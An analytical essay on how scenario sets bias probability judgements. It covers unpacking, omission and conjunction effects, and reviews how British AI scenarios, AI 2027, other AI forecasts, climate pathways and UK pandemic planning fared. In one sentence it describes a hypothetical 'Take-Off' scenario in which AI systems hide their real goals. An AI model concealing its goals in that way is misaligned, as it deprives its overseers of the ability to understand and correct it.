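The students who saw the short list answered almost exactly as if the missing causes did not exist. A third group of 26 saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches, and assigned 22.7 per cent to "all other problems", which should have had 61.1 per cent. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. A scenario set that leaves out some routes to a disaster could therefore make the disaster seem less likely and the remaining routes seem more important.

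The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. The 13 who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" 6.0 per cent. The 16 who saw the short tree gave it 21.5 per cent, when it should have had 44.1. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That may be slightly harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing probability into "all other problems" and the students moved only 16 per cent. Both groups of mechanics were small, however. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust completely.

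AI experts may find it harder than the mechanics did to fill gaps from memory. The mechanics had seen cars fail for every reason on the full tree, but nobody has seen most of the futures that an AI scenario set might omit.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested poor recall against two other possible reasons for the effect. People may be unsure which causes belong in which category, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. With scenarios, a prompt to think of missing futures would help readers who had forgotten them, but readers who trusted the publisher too much would benefit more from a list of what the team had left out, such as the one the Centre for Future Generations published.

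### Splitting one possibility into several

The figure of 46.8 per cent is correct only if the students who saw the full tree judged well. They may not have, because naming causes separately can make people judge them more probable. In the same study, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (reprinted in 2012 as *Fault Trees*) found that people judged a branch more important when it was split in two.

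Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation for such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death from an accident" and "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" mean the same thing, but people tend to judge the longer description more likely. Psychologists call splitting a description into its components "unpacking".

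Doctors also judge possibilities to be more likely when they are listed separately. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others did the same for a list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. The first group gave "none of the above" 50 per cent, while the second gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69 per cent. Gastroenteritis fell from 31 per cent on the short list to 16 per cent on the long one. As in the car study, the doctors were told that their probabilities should add up to 100 per cent.

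The longer list may have reminded some doctors of illnesses they had overlooked. Forgetting cannot easily explain the next experiment, in which 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes:

- he dies in hospital (average estimate 14 per cent)
- he leaves hospital but dies within a year (26 per cent)
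- he lives for between one and ten years (55 per cent)
- he lives for more than ten years (69 per cent)

The patient must die in exactly one of these periods, but the physicians' average probabilities add up to 164 per cent. The physicians all knew that a patient could die before or after the period they were judging. Redelmeier and colleagues think the physicians gave that period extra weight because their attention was on it. A planner should therefore expect readers to judge a scenario more probable once it is named, even if they had all thought of it already.

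### One rule that produces both effects

Support theory explains how leaving a future out can lower its judged probability while spelling it out raises it. Each description has a level of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. When someone compares description A with its alternative B, the judged probability of A is

P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is the support. Unpacking a description usually increases its total support.

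Suppose that AI progress must either take off, continue steadily or reach a plateau. When someone names these futures, they have support of 4, 3 and 3. When nobody names a future, it still counts as part of "anything else", but with only half its support. These numbers are invented, and the theory does not require the reduction to be a half. The judged probabilities, in per cent, would be:

| What people see | Take-off | Steady progress | Plateau | Total |
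|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three futures | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Take-off, steady progress and "anything else" | 47 | 35 | 18 | 100 |
| One future each, judged by three separate groups | 57 | 46 | 46 | 149 |

The second row resembles the car study, where people judge the missing possibility less likely and the others more likely. The third resembles the heart attack study, where people judge every possibility more likely because each group sees only its own possibility named.

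The formula also predicts that the total will be 100 per cent when there are only two descriptions. Redelmeier and colleagues tested this by asking 149 medical students in Toronto about the same heart attack patient. Half estimated the chance that he would survive his stay in hospital and half the chance that he would die there. Their average estimates were 78 and 21 per cent, which add up to 99. People therefore overestimate specific possibilities compared with vague ones, rather than overestimating everything they judge.

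A wider set will therefore improve judgement if it names futures that readers had neglected, but may worsen it if it divides one kind of future more finely than the others. If a set has four versions of a take-off and one plateau, readers may come to think a take-off more likely just because they have seen four ways for it to happen. Duplicates distort an average by adding weight, as in the comparison of plans A and B, but they can also change what readers believe before anyone calculates one.

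The experiments do not establish how many scenarios would be best. Nobody knows the true probability that the woman at Stanford had gastroenteritis, so the answers to the short and long lists show only that the doctors were inconsistent. The estimates in the heart attack study are easier to check, because hospitals have records of how such patients fare. All four groups of physicians gave estimates above the frequencies in the medical literature.

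### Adding detail to a story

A scenario usually introduces details as well as another possibility, and each added detail should make the scenario less likely. For example, a major cyberattack leading the US and China to sign an AI treaty cannot be more likely than the two countries signing one for any reason, because every future in which that happens includes a treaty. Judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

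Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high, for the invasion and the suspension. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

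The effect was smaller for a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption. Forecasters put the probability of this at 0.22 per cent by itself and 0.36 per cent together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that anyone who imagines such a fall in consumption will probably think of higher prices without being prompted. In a similar test with 245 students, the estimated probability was 2.2 per cent for a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and 3.1 per cent for an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

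Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version, so none of them made a contradictory pair of estimates. Some would surely have noticed the problem if they had seen both. But readers of a published scenario also usually see only the detailed version, so the design is fairly realistic in that respect. A more serious limitation is that Tversky and Kahneman chose problems they expected to cause the error, so their results show that professionals can make it but not how often they do.

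Judgements depend on how details are linked as well as how many there are. In another problem, 58 per cent of 115 students wrongly thought that a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the researchers paired the man's heart attack with the age of a different, unrelated man, the error rate fell to 29 per cent. People expect age and heart attacks to go together, which makes the combination feel likely.

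The causal links in scenarios such as AI 2027 let critics dispute a particular step, but they may also make the whole sequence seem more probable than it is. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities.

They also warn that scenarios favour outcomes with a single clear path, such as the success of a careful plan, over outcomes that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. A reader of *AI 2040* may overestimate the chance that its treaty would work, because the story describes one way for the treaty to succeed and the treaty could fail in hundreds of ways that nobody has written about.

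However, lowering the estimate is not always the right correction. The mention of Poland may have reminded some forecasters of a real danger. Someone who came to believe that the invasion and the suspension had a 0.47 per cent chance of both happening should have raised their estimate for a suspension to at least that.

### Experts who work through many scenarios

People in these tests read a few lines and answered, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock gave experts a task closer to a scenario workshop. In exercises described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts on particular countries worked through many possible futures for those countries. They came to see more routes to each outcome and raised their estimates, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one.

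The exercises inflated the estimates of "foxes", experts who draw on many ideas, more than those of "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, even though foxes were the better forecasters in the rest of Tetlock's research. According to Collins's notes on *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes surprised by an event revised their beliefs by about 59 per cent of the amount that their earlier estimates implied they should, compared with 19 per cent for hedgehogs. The same willingness to change one's mind that helps when the evidence is real can do harm when the only new material is a story. A planning team therefore can't rely on open-minded experts to resist its scenarios.

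The inflation is at least easy to detect, because the probabilities add up to more than one. Checking the sum doesn't reveal omissions. The students given the short list of car faults made estimates that summed to 100 but were still badly wrong about the faults it left out.

### From estimates to decisions

A change in someone's estimates matters more if it also changes what they do. Redelmeier and colleagues tested for a change in decisions by describing a woman with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students. All the students read that many diagnoses were possible, but the text given to one half mentioned only sinusitis, while the text given to the other half listed five diagnoses, including a brain infection and bleeding around the brain. A brain scan was recommended by 20 per cent of the students who read the short text and 32 per cent of those who read the long one.

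The study is good evidence that a longer list can change a decision even when it adds no facts about the case. A minister whose briefing lists five AI crises may approve more safety tests than one whose briefing lists one, even if both have heard of all five. The study doesn't show which group gave better advice, because the extra scans might have caught a serious illness or wasted money.

Slovic and colleagues describe a case outside the laboratory, in which scientists working on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, warned the public about the remote risk of contamination by newly created organisms. At first people praised them for acting responsibly. Speculation then grew, the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and in much of the discussion people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. A single episode without a comparison group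 is much weaker evidence than an experiment, but this one was a real public argument that lasted far longer than any laboratory session.

Scenarios may also correct overconfidence. When people are asked for a range that has a 98 per cent chance of containing an unknown figure, the figure should fall outside it 2 per cent of the time, but Slovic and colleagues report that it does so 20 to 50 per cent of the time. Experts are overconfident too. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed, and each gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of being right. None of the seven ranges included the true height.

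Paul Schoemaker, who studies strategic planning, published experiments on scenarios and overconfidence in the *Strategic Management Journal* in 1993. He argued that scenarios use one bias to counteract another. People find a coherent story more believable than they should, so a story about an outcome they had dismissed can persuade them to widen a range that was too narrow. This is a good reason to include a surprising scenario even if the story makes it seem more likely than it is. But wider ranges are better only if they contain the true value about as often as they are supposed to. A range from zero to infinity would always contain it but would be useless to a planner.

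*Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) provides the most direct evidence on scenarios chosen by where a plan fails. It reports two experiments on the output of scenario discovery, along with interviews with decision-makers. Analysts can sometimes describe a plan's failures more accurately, and with fewer conditions, by combining several uncertain inputs into one. In the example of AI inspections, they might replace the growth of AI capabilities and the number of inspectors with a single measure of how far inspectors are falling behind. Participants preferred these more accurate and simpler descriptions, but mainly when the combined inputs were similar in meaning. A mixture of chip prices and public trust, for example, would be hard to interpret even if it predicted failure well.

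In the interviews, experts found scenarios from traditional, qualitative methods easier to understand and more useful for deciding what a study should cover. They thought computer-derived scenarios contained more relevant information and were more useful for weighing trade-offs and choosing between options. Parker and colleagues reported these opinions but did not establish that anyone who used computer-derived scenarios made better decisions.

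### Correcting both errors

One remedy is to require the probabilities of mutually exclusive scenarios to sum to 100 per cent. A team can do this after collecting the estimates by dividing each one by the total. In the invented example, the three separate groups gave 57, 46 and 46 per cent, which add up to 149 per cent. Dividing each by 1.49 gives 38, 31 and 31 per cent, close to the 40, 30 and 30 that people would have given if they had seen all three futures.

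But dividing by the total corrects only inflated estimates, not the effect of omitting a scenario. In the group that saw only take-off, steady progress and "anything else", the estimates already sum to 100 per cent, so a plateau still gets 18 per cent instead of 30. If the team also leaves out "anything else", dividing by the total forces readers to treat the listed scenarios as the only possible futures.

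To counter omission, Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to break up broad categories and compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. An AI planner could ask people outside the team to suggest specific futures for the "none of these" category before anyone estimates its probability. The planner would then need to divide the other categories about as finely, because otherwise the added detail would inflate the estimate for "none of these". The team could also show half of an expert panel one grouping of the futures and the other half a different one. If the estimates for a take-off were 25 per cent in one half and 45 per cent in the other, the team would know not to put much trust in either.

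The conjunction fallacy needs a different correction, and small changes to the question can help a lot. In another version of the heart attack problem, Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65 per cent of the students gave a higher figure for the second question, which is impossible. When another group first estimated the percentage of men over 55, the error rate fell to 31 per cent. It was 25 per cent when the researchers asked for numbers of men out of 100 instead of percentages, and 11 per cent when they made both changes.

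A planner could ask experts about AI in the same way, by having them imagine 100 possible futures and say how many include a US–China treaty by 2035, then how many include a major cyberattack, and finally how many include both. Asking in this order makes it easier to see that the last number can't exceed either of the others. The method may work less well for complicated stories, because Tversky and Kahneman found the error much harder to prevent in a problem about a vividly described person.

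Some evidence suggests that correcting estimates afterwards also makes them more accurate. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* reports that analysts were prone to unpacking effects whether or not they used a standard technique for comparing hypotheses, and that the technique did not make them more accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up correctly, then combining the analysts' answers, cut the average error by 61 per cent. That figure covers both steps, and averaging many people's estimates often improves accuracy by itself.

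Training has a smaller effect. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested a training module in a four-year series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The module took less than an hour and improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent compared with untrained forecasters. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between a forecast and what happened. Collins's notes on *Better forecasting* describe two kinds of training in the project, one in probabilistic reasoning and one in developing scenarios. The scenario training taught people to consider best and worst cases and to make the probabilities of their options add up to 100 per cent. Chang and colleagues report the improvement for a whole module, so we cannot tell from it how much any single rule contributed.

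Tournament organisers could score those forecasts because the outcomes were known before the project ended. Nobody can yet score a forecast about AI in 2040, but researchers could run a similar test over a shorter period. They could randomly assign officials a narrow or wide set of AI scenarios, with brief or detailed stories, and ask for forecasts about the next year, such as the length of software task that AI systems will be able to complete. They could also ask each official to divide a fixed budget between several preparations, and repeat the questions months later, after officials had discussed the scenarios with colleagues. Most of the experiments on scenarios and probability measured people's first reaction to a short text, whereas a government usually debates a policy for months before adopting it.

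## What earlier scenario sets left out

Events ultimately show whether a scenario set left out something important. The remedy depends on the cause of the omission. If a selection rule excluded the future that happened, planners can change the rule. If the set had no factor to represent that future, they can add one. If they considered that future but misjudged it, they need better evidence or judgement.

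### Britain's revision of its AI scenarios

In June 2026, the Government Office for Science replaced its 2023 AI scenarios and published its reasons for the changes. The main ones were:

| 2023 scenario | 2026 scenario | Main changes in score |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Adoption from 2 to 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability from 3 to 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption from 3 to 5 |
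| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, merged with Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-Off | Safety from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 |
| None | Augmented Growth | New scenario |

The office renamed "AI Disappoints" to "Slow Burn" because it now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. Even if capabilities improve slowly, companies can find new uses for existing systems. Both versions of the scenario score 1 for capability, but in "Slow Burn" that score now means AI that writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. The 2023 team had included slow progress but underestimated how capable AI would be even if progress slowed.

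"AI Disrupts the Workforce" also had too low a score for use. The office raised it from a middling 3 to 5 because AI can displace workers on a large scale only if many firms adopt it. A closer consistency check of the original scenario might have caught the problem.

The Government Office for Science deliberately left largely favourable scenarios out of its 2023 set, which is why that set had nothing like "Augmented Growth", a scenario from 2026. In "Augmented Growth", AI matches an average person at most mental tasks by 2030, but people still supervise most of the work, unemployment is stable and allied countries share safety standards. Many workers also depend so heavily on AI that they struggle when it fails. The scenario scores 5 for global cooperation, even though the 2026 team again excluded new UK policies.

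The merger of the two advanced-AI scenarios is harder to justify. The office combined them because they overlapped, and both did involve AI systems that might not do what people intend. But one had tightly controlled AI in heavy use, and the other had open models that anyone could run. Their 2023 scores differed by a total of 11 points across the five factors, the second-largest difference among the ten possible pairs.

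The merger left "Take-Off" as the only scenario in which AI surpasses experts at almost everything. In that scenario, AI systems hide their real goals, and leading developers have stopped releasing open-weight models, so planners can no longer use the set to examine extremely capable AI that is either widely available or fairly safe.

The first of these gaps could matter a great deal. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner also expected open models to fade, and *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) lists this as the essay's clearest error. The scorecard graded eight of the essay's main predictions and found three on track, one wrong, and four still open or too early to judge. According to the Government Office for Science, open-weight models have recently taken about three months to match closed ones. Developers could still stop releasing them by 2029,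 but the scenario set should not depend on that.

### Whether the slowest scenario is still possible

"Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" follow the same capability trajectory, with progress slowing after 2028. By 2030, AI in fields such as software engineering can finish tasks that would take an experienced person days. It supports scientific research but produces few new insights of its own. It also struggles with open-ended work and occasionally needs a person to step in.

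By December 2026, AI had passed parts of this description. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October. AI also seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September, although formal validation could take several years. The Government Office for Science lists mathematics among the fields in which AI far outperforms experts only in its middle trajectory. The office also cites early signs from April 2026 that AI could complete some software tasks that take people weeks.

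Other parts of the trajectory could still be right. Mathematics and programming are easier to train than negotiation or strategy because a computer can check a proof or a program automatically. AI in 2030 might therefore be superb at mathematics and still need supervision in ordinary office work. The low adoption in "Slow Burn" is also possible, because law, cost and public opposition can limit the use of even very capable systems. A slowdown remains plausible, but it would begin from a higher level than the scenario describes. The office should also rewrite the scenario's account of new insights.

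Neither slow scenario includes a deliberate slowdown. Progress slows because of shortages of chips and data, the limits of current methods, or conflict that disrupts supply chains. A pause agreed by companies or foreign governments would not break the rule against new British policy, but none of the five scenarios includes one.

### The record of "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026 called *What 2026 Looks Like*. It was a blog post by one person, so a rule requiring peer-reviewed sources would have excluded it. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded its 35 predictions for the first three years:

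| Year | Correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The evaluation's own totals are 8 partly correct and 6 wrong, but its yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.)

Just over half of the predictions were entirely correct, which is impressive for such specific claims. The share that were wrong rose from about one in ten in the first two years to almost one in three in 2024, as expected when each year of the story builds on the last.

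Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that Kokotajlo's technical predictions held up but most of his political and cultural ones did not. He correctly expected chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and then agents. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, lists some of the misses. Kokotajlo expected the US to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022, and the rise in AI-generated propaganda he predicted did not happen. One technical prediction was also much too late, since he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and it did so in 2022.

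These look like misjudgements rather than omissions, because the essay did cover export controls and propaganda. Nardo argues that people predicted AI capabilities well by taking steady trends seriously, and that this method works poorly for politics. If so, a scenario team that recruits people for their record of predicting AI capabilities should not expect them to predict the rest of a scenario equally well.

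### How AI 2027 has fared

Kokotajlo and colleagues made predictive accuracy their goal for AI 2027, so it is fair to grade it as a forecast. The group did this itself in February 2026, when *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that most qualitative predictions were on pace but that the numerical measures had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed. At that speed, events the scenario puts a year apart would be about 18 months apart.

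The average combined accurate predictions with inaccurate ones. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. Lifland and Kokotajlo got different results when they averaged individual predictions instead of categories, with a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent.

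The gap then narrowed. A preliminary update in July put the pace at about 75 per cent, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70 to 90 per cent in August. In AI 2027, the largest AI company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. According to Todd, Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

In November, the group concluded that one crucial part of the AI 2027 scenario was happening ahead of schedule. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI's contribution alone would raise progress to about 1.7 times the historical rate, a level AI 2027 reaches five months later. Less than three months earlier, their own model had given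 this a chance of under 4 per cent, even with the inputs of the author who expected the fastest progress.

This is weaker evidence than a test score or a revenue figure. METR would not have been surprised by a true overall speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and the share due to AI was a guess. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. But they took the estimate seriously enough to forecast that AI would outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed its development.

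*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. (An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.) By August, his median was November 2027. A planner who dropped fast scenarios in February because progress was behind the schedule in *AI 2027* would have needed to restore them by November.

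### Who underestimated AI

Todd scored forecasts covering the 18 months to October 2026 and found that almost everyone had underestimated how fast AI would progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Developments they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
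|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
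| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

Most other forecasters were less optimistic than Todd about the two test scores, so their errors were typically even larger. The researchers' estimate in the last row is the median from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people. Todd did not foresee the breakthrough either, and gave it a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

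Todd's main explanation for the errors is that forecasters did not know in early 2025 whether the faster AI progress of 2024 would last. Many of Todd's own forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. One misjudgement about the trend could have caused most of the six errors in the table, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Lifland and Kokotajlo cite a survey in which respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting a score of 88 per cent by the end of 2025 when the actual figure was 81 per cent. The respondents underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

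### What the forecasts say about strict criteria

These results give planners some reason to worry that strict criteria are too conservative. If a team in early 2025 had admitted only scenarios that most experts considered likely within its time frame, it would have had good grounds to reject one in which AI solved a famous open problem in 2026, because the median expert expected this almost three decades later. Requiring published papers as evidence would probably have made the problem worse, since the evidence in them is often more than a year old.

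But a low probability need not exclude a scenario. Even Todd's 7 per cent would have been more than enough to include one in most sets. Experts chose the final five British scenarios of 2023 by vote, and two of them had the highest score for capability. Experts who underestimate the speed of progress can still include a fast scenario when asked for a diverse set.

Some strict rules might even have helped. For example, a rule that every scenario must start from measured trends would have drawn attention to the acceleration of 2024, which many forecasters discounted. To find out whether strictness causes omissions, researchers would need to apply a strict rule and a permissive one to the same candidate scenarios and wait to see what happens. Todd scored people's estimates, which doesn't test the effect of selection rules.

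### Missing and excessive emissions in climate scenarios

Climate researchers have a longer record of building scenarios, with errors in both directions. The IPCC based its 40 emissions scenarios of 2000 on four storylines developed largely by judgement. In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) tested these storylines with cross-impact balances, the method that scores how each part of a scenario promotes or hinders the others. A computer then ranked a very large number of other combinations of these parts by internal consistency.

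The four storylines varied widely in consistency, and the set underrepresented one type of future, in which development is highly carbon-intensive. The most likely explanation is that the storyline writers chose their combinations without searching all the alternatives. A missing factor was not the cause, because the computer found these futures by recombining elements of the existing storylines. The futures were also consistent, so no consistency rule had excluded them.

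The omission looked serious in the 2000s, when global carbon dioxide emissions grew by roughly 3 per cent a year, largely because China was burning much more coal. Growth slowed in the 2010s, so someone who checked the scenarios in 2010 would have judged the omission more harshly than someone who checked them in 2020.

Critics of RCP8.5, the highest of the emissions pathways that climate modellers adopted next, had the opposite complaint. Many studies had presented it as "business as usual", or what would happen without new climate policy. Hausfather and Peters (2020) objected in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* that coal use would generally have to rise about fivefold by the end of the century for emissions to follow this pathway. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) replied in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* that the pathway's total emissions from 2005 to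 2020 were within 1 per cent of actual emissions.

Both claims can be true, because a pathway can match 15 years of emissions and still need an unrealistic amount of coal later.

The new scenarios for the next generation of climate models still include a high-emissions scenario, but its emissions are lower than in the old one. Van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the new scenarios, consider the old high-end emissions implausible now that renewable energy is cheaper, more countries have climate policies and emissions have grown more slowly.

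Modellers still had reason to include RCP8.5, because a very high pathway helps them study how the climate responds to strong warming, and because a wider range of futures seemed possible when they developed it. The clearer mistake was to treat an extreme scenario as the expected one. RCP8.5 also became less plausible partly because of policies and technologies that it left out, so it was not a forecast of what would happen with them.

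### The pandemic Britain prepared for

The British government's 2017 *National Risk Register* had separate entries for pandemic influenza and new infectious diseases. Its worst case for influenza was up to 750,000 deaths, but for a new disease it was several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths. The register therefore included no severe pandemic of an unfamiliar disease.

This was partly a misjudgement based on precedent. SARS, the closest earlier relative of COVID-19 to cause a major outbreak, spread mainly from people who were already visibly ill, so it was possible to find and isolate them. COVID-19 also spread through people without symptoms, as Mengesha and colleagues note. A rule requiring precedents would have supported the same mistake.

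Pandemic scenarios also left out whether people spread a disease before they feel ill. Combining that question with whether the disease is severe would have given planners four cases to consider, including a severe disease that spreads before symptoms appear, whichever virus caused it. Planners could then have asked how they would test and isolate people who felt well.

The influenza plan made this question seem less urgent because it assumed that nobody could stop a pandemic virus from spreading, and it concentrated on treating patients and keeping services running. An official review later recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios and paying more attention to how risks affect one another. A wider range helps only if the scenarios call for different responses. Ten influenza scenarios that differed only in their death tolls would still have left out the possibility of stopping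 the spread.

### Judging omissions fairly

A scenario set is better judged by whether it prepared its users for what happened than by whether every scenario came true. Britain's five AI scenarios all describe 2030, so they cannot all come true, and the Government Office for Science expects the real future to combine parts of several. Britain's pandemic planning failed to prepare its users, even though its top risk was the right type of emergency.

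Hindsight also makes selection rules look worse than they are, because few people remember the rejected scenarios that never happened. Suppose a team rejects 100 strange, independent scenarios, each with a 2 per cent chance of happening. On average, two will happen, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Critics will probably be able to point to an omission, even though the team was right to consider every one of those scenarios unlikely.

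The same problem affects the praise for bold forecasts. People still discuss *What 2026 Looks Like* because it did well. Luu, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, recalls an earlier review of futurists' predictions, which found that both the predictions and the reasoning behind them were generally wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast that AI would score 75 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025, but the best score it cites is 37.2 per cent. Sceptics make bold errors too. In November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but Luu notes that its revenue grew by 22 per cent in 2025.

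Planners can reduce these distortions by writing down their judgements in advance. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra chose five kinds of task and, for each, gave AI about an 80 per cent chance of doing one thing by the end of the year and about a 20 per cent chance of doing something harder (Cotra, 2026, *Hurtling through 2026*). If those probabilities are right, about five of the ten forecasts should come true. Nine coming true would suggest that Cotra was too cautious, and only one would suggest too bold a view.

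A scenario team could publish the candidates it rejects, give each a rough probability of coming true by a set date, and have someone outside the team check the results. If the team rejected 100 scenarios at 2 per cent each and two came true, it would have little reason to change its selection rule. It would have a strong reason if 20 came true, unless a single surprise, such as the acceleration of 2024, had caused most of them.
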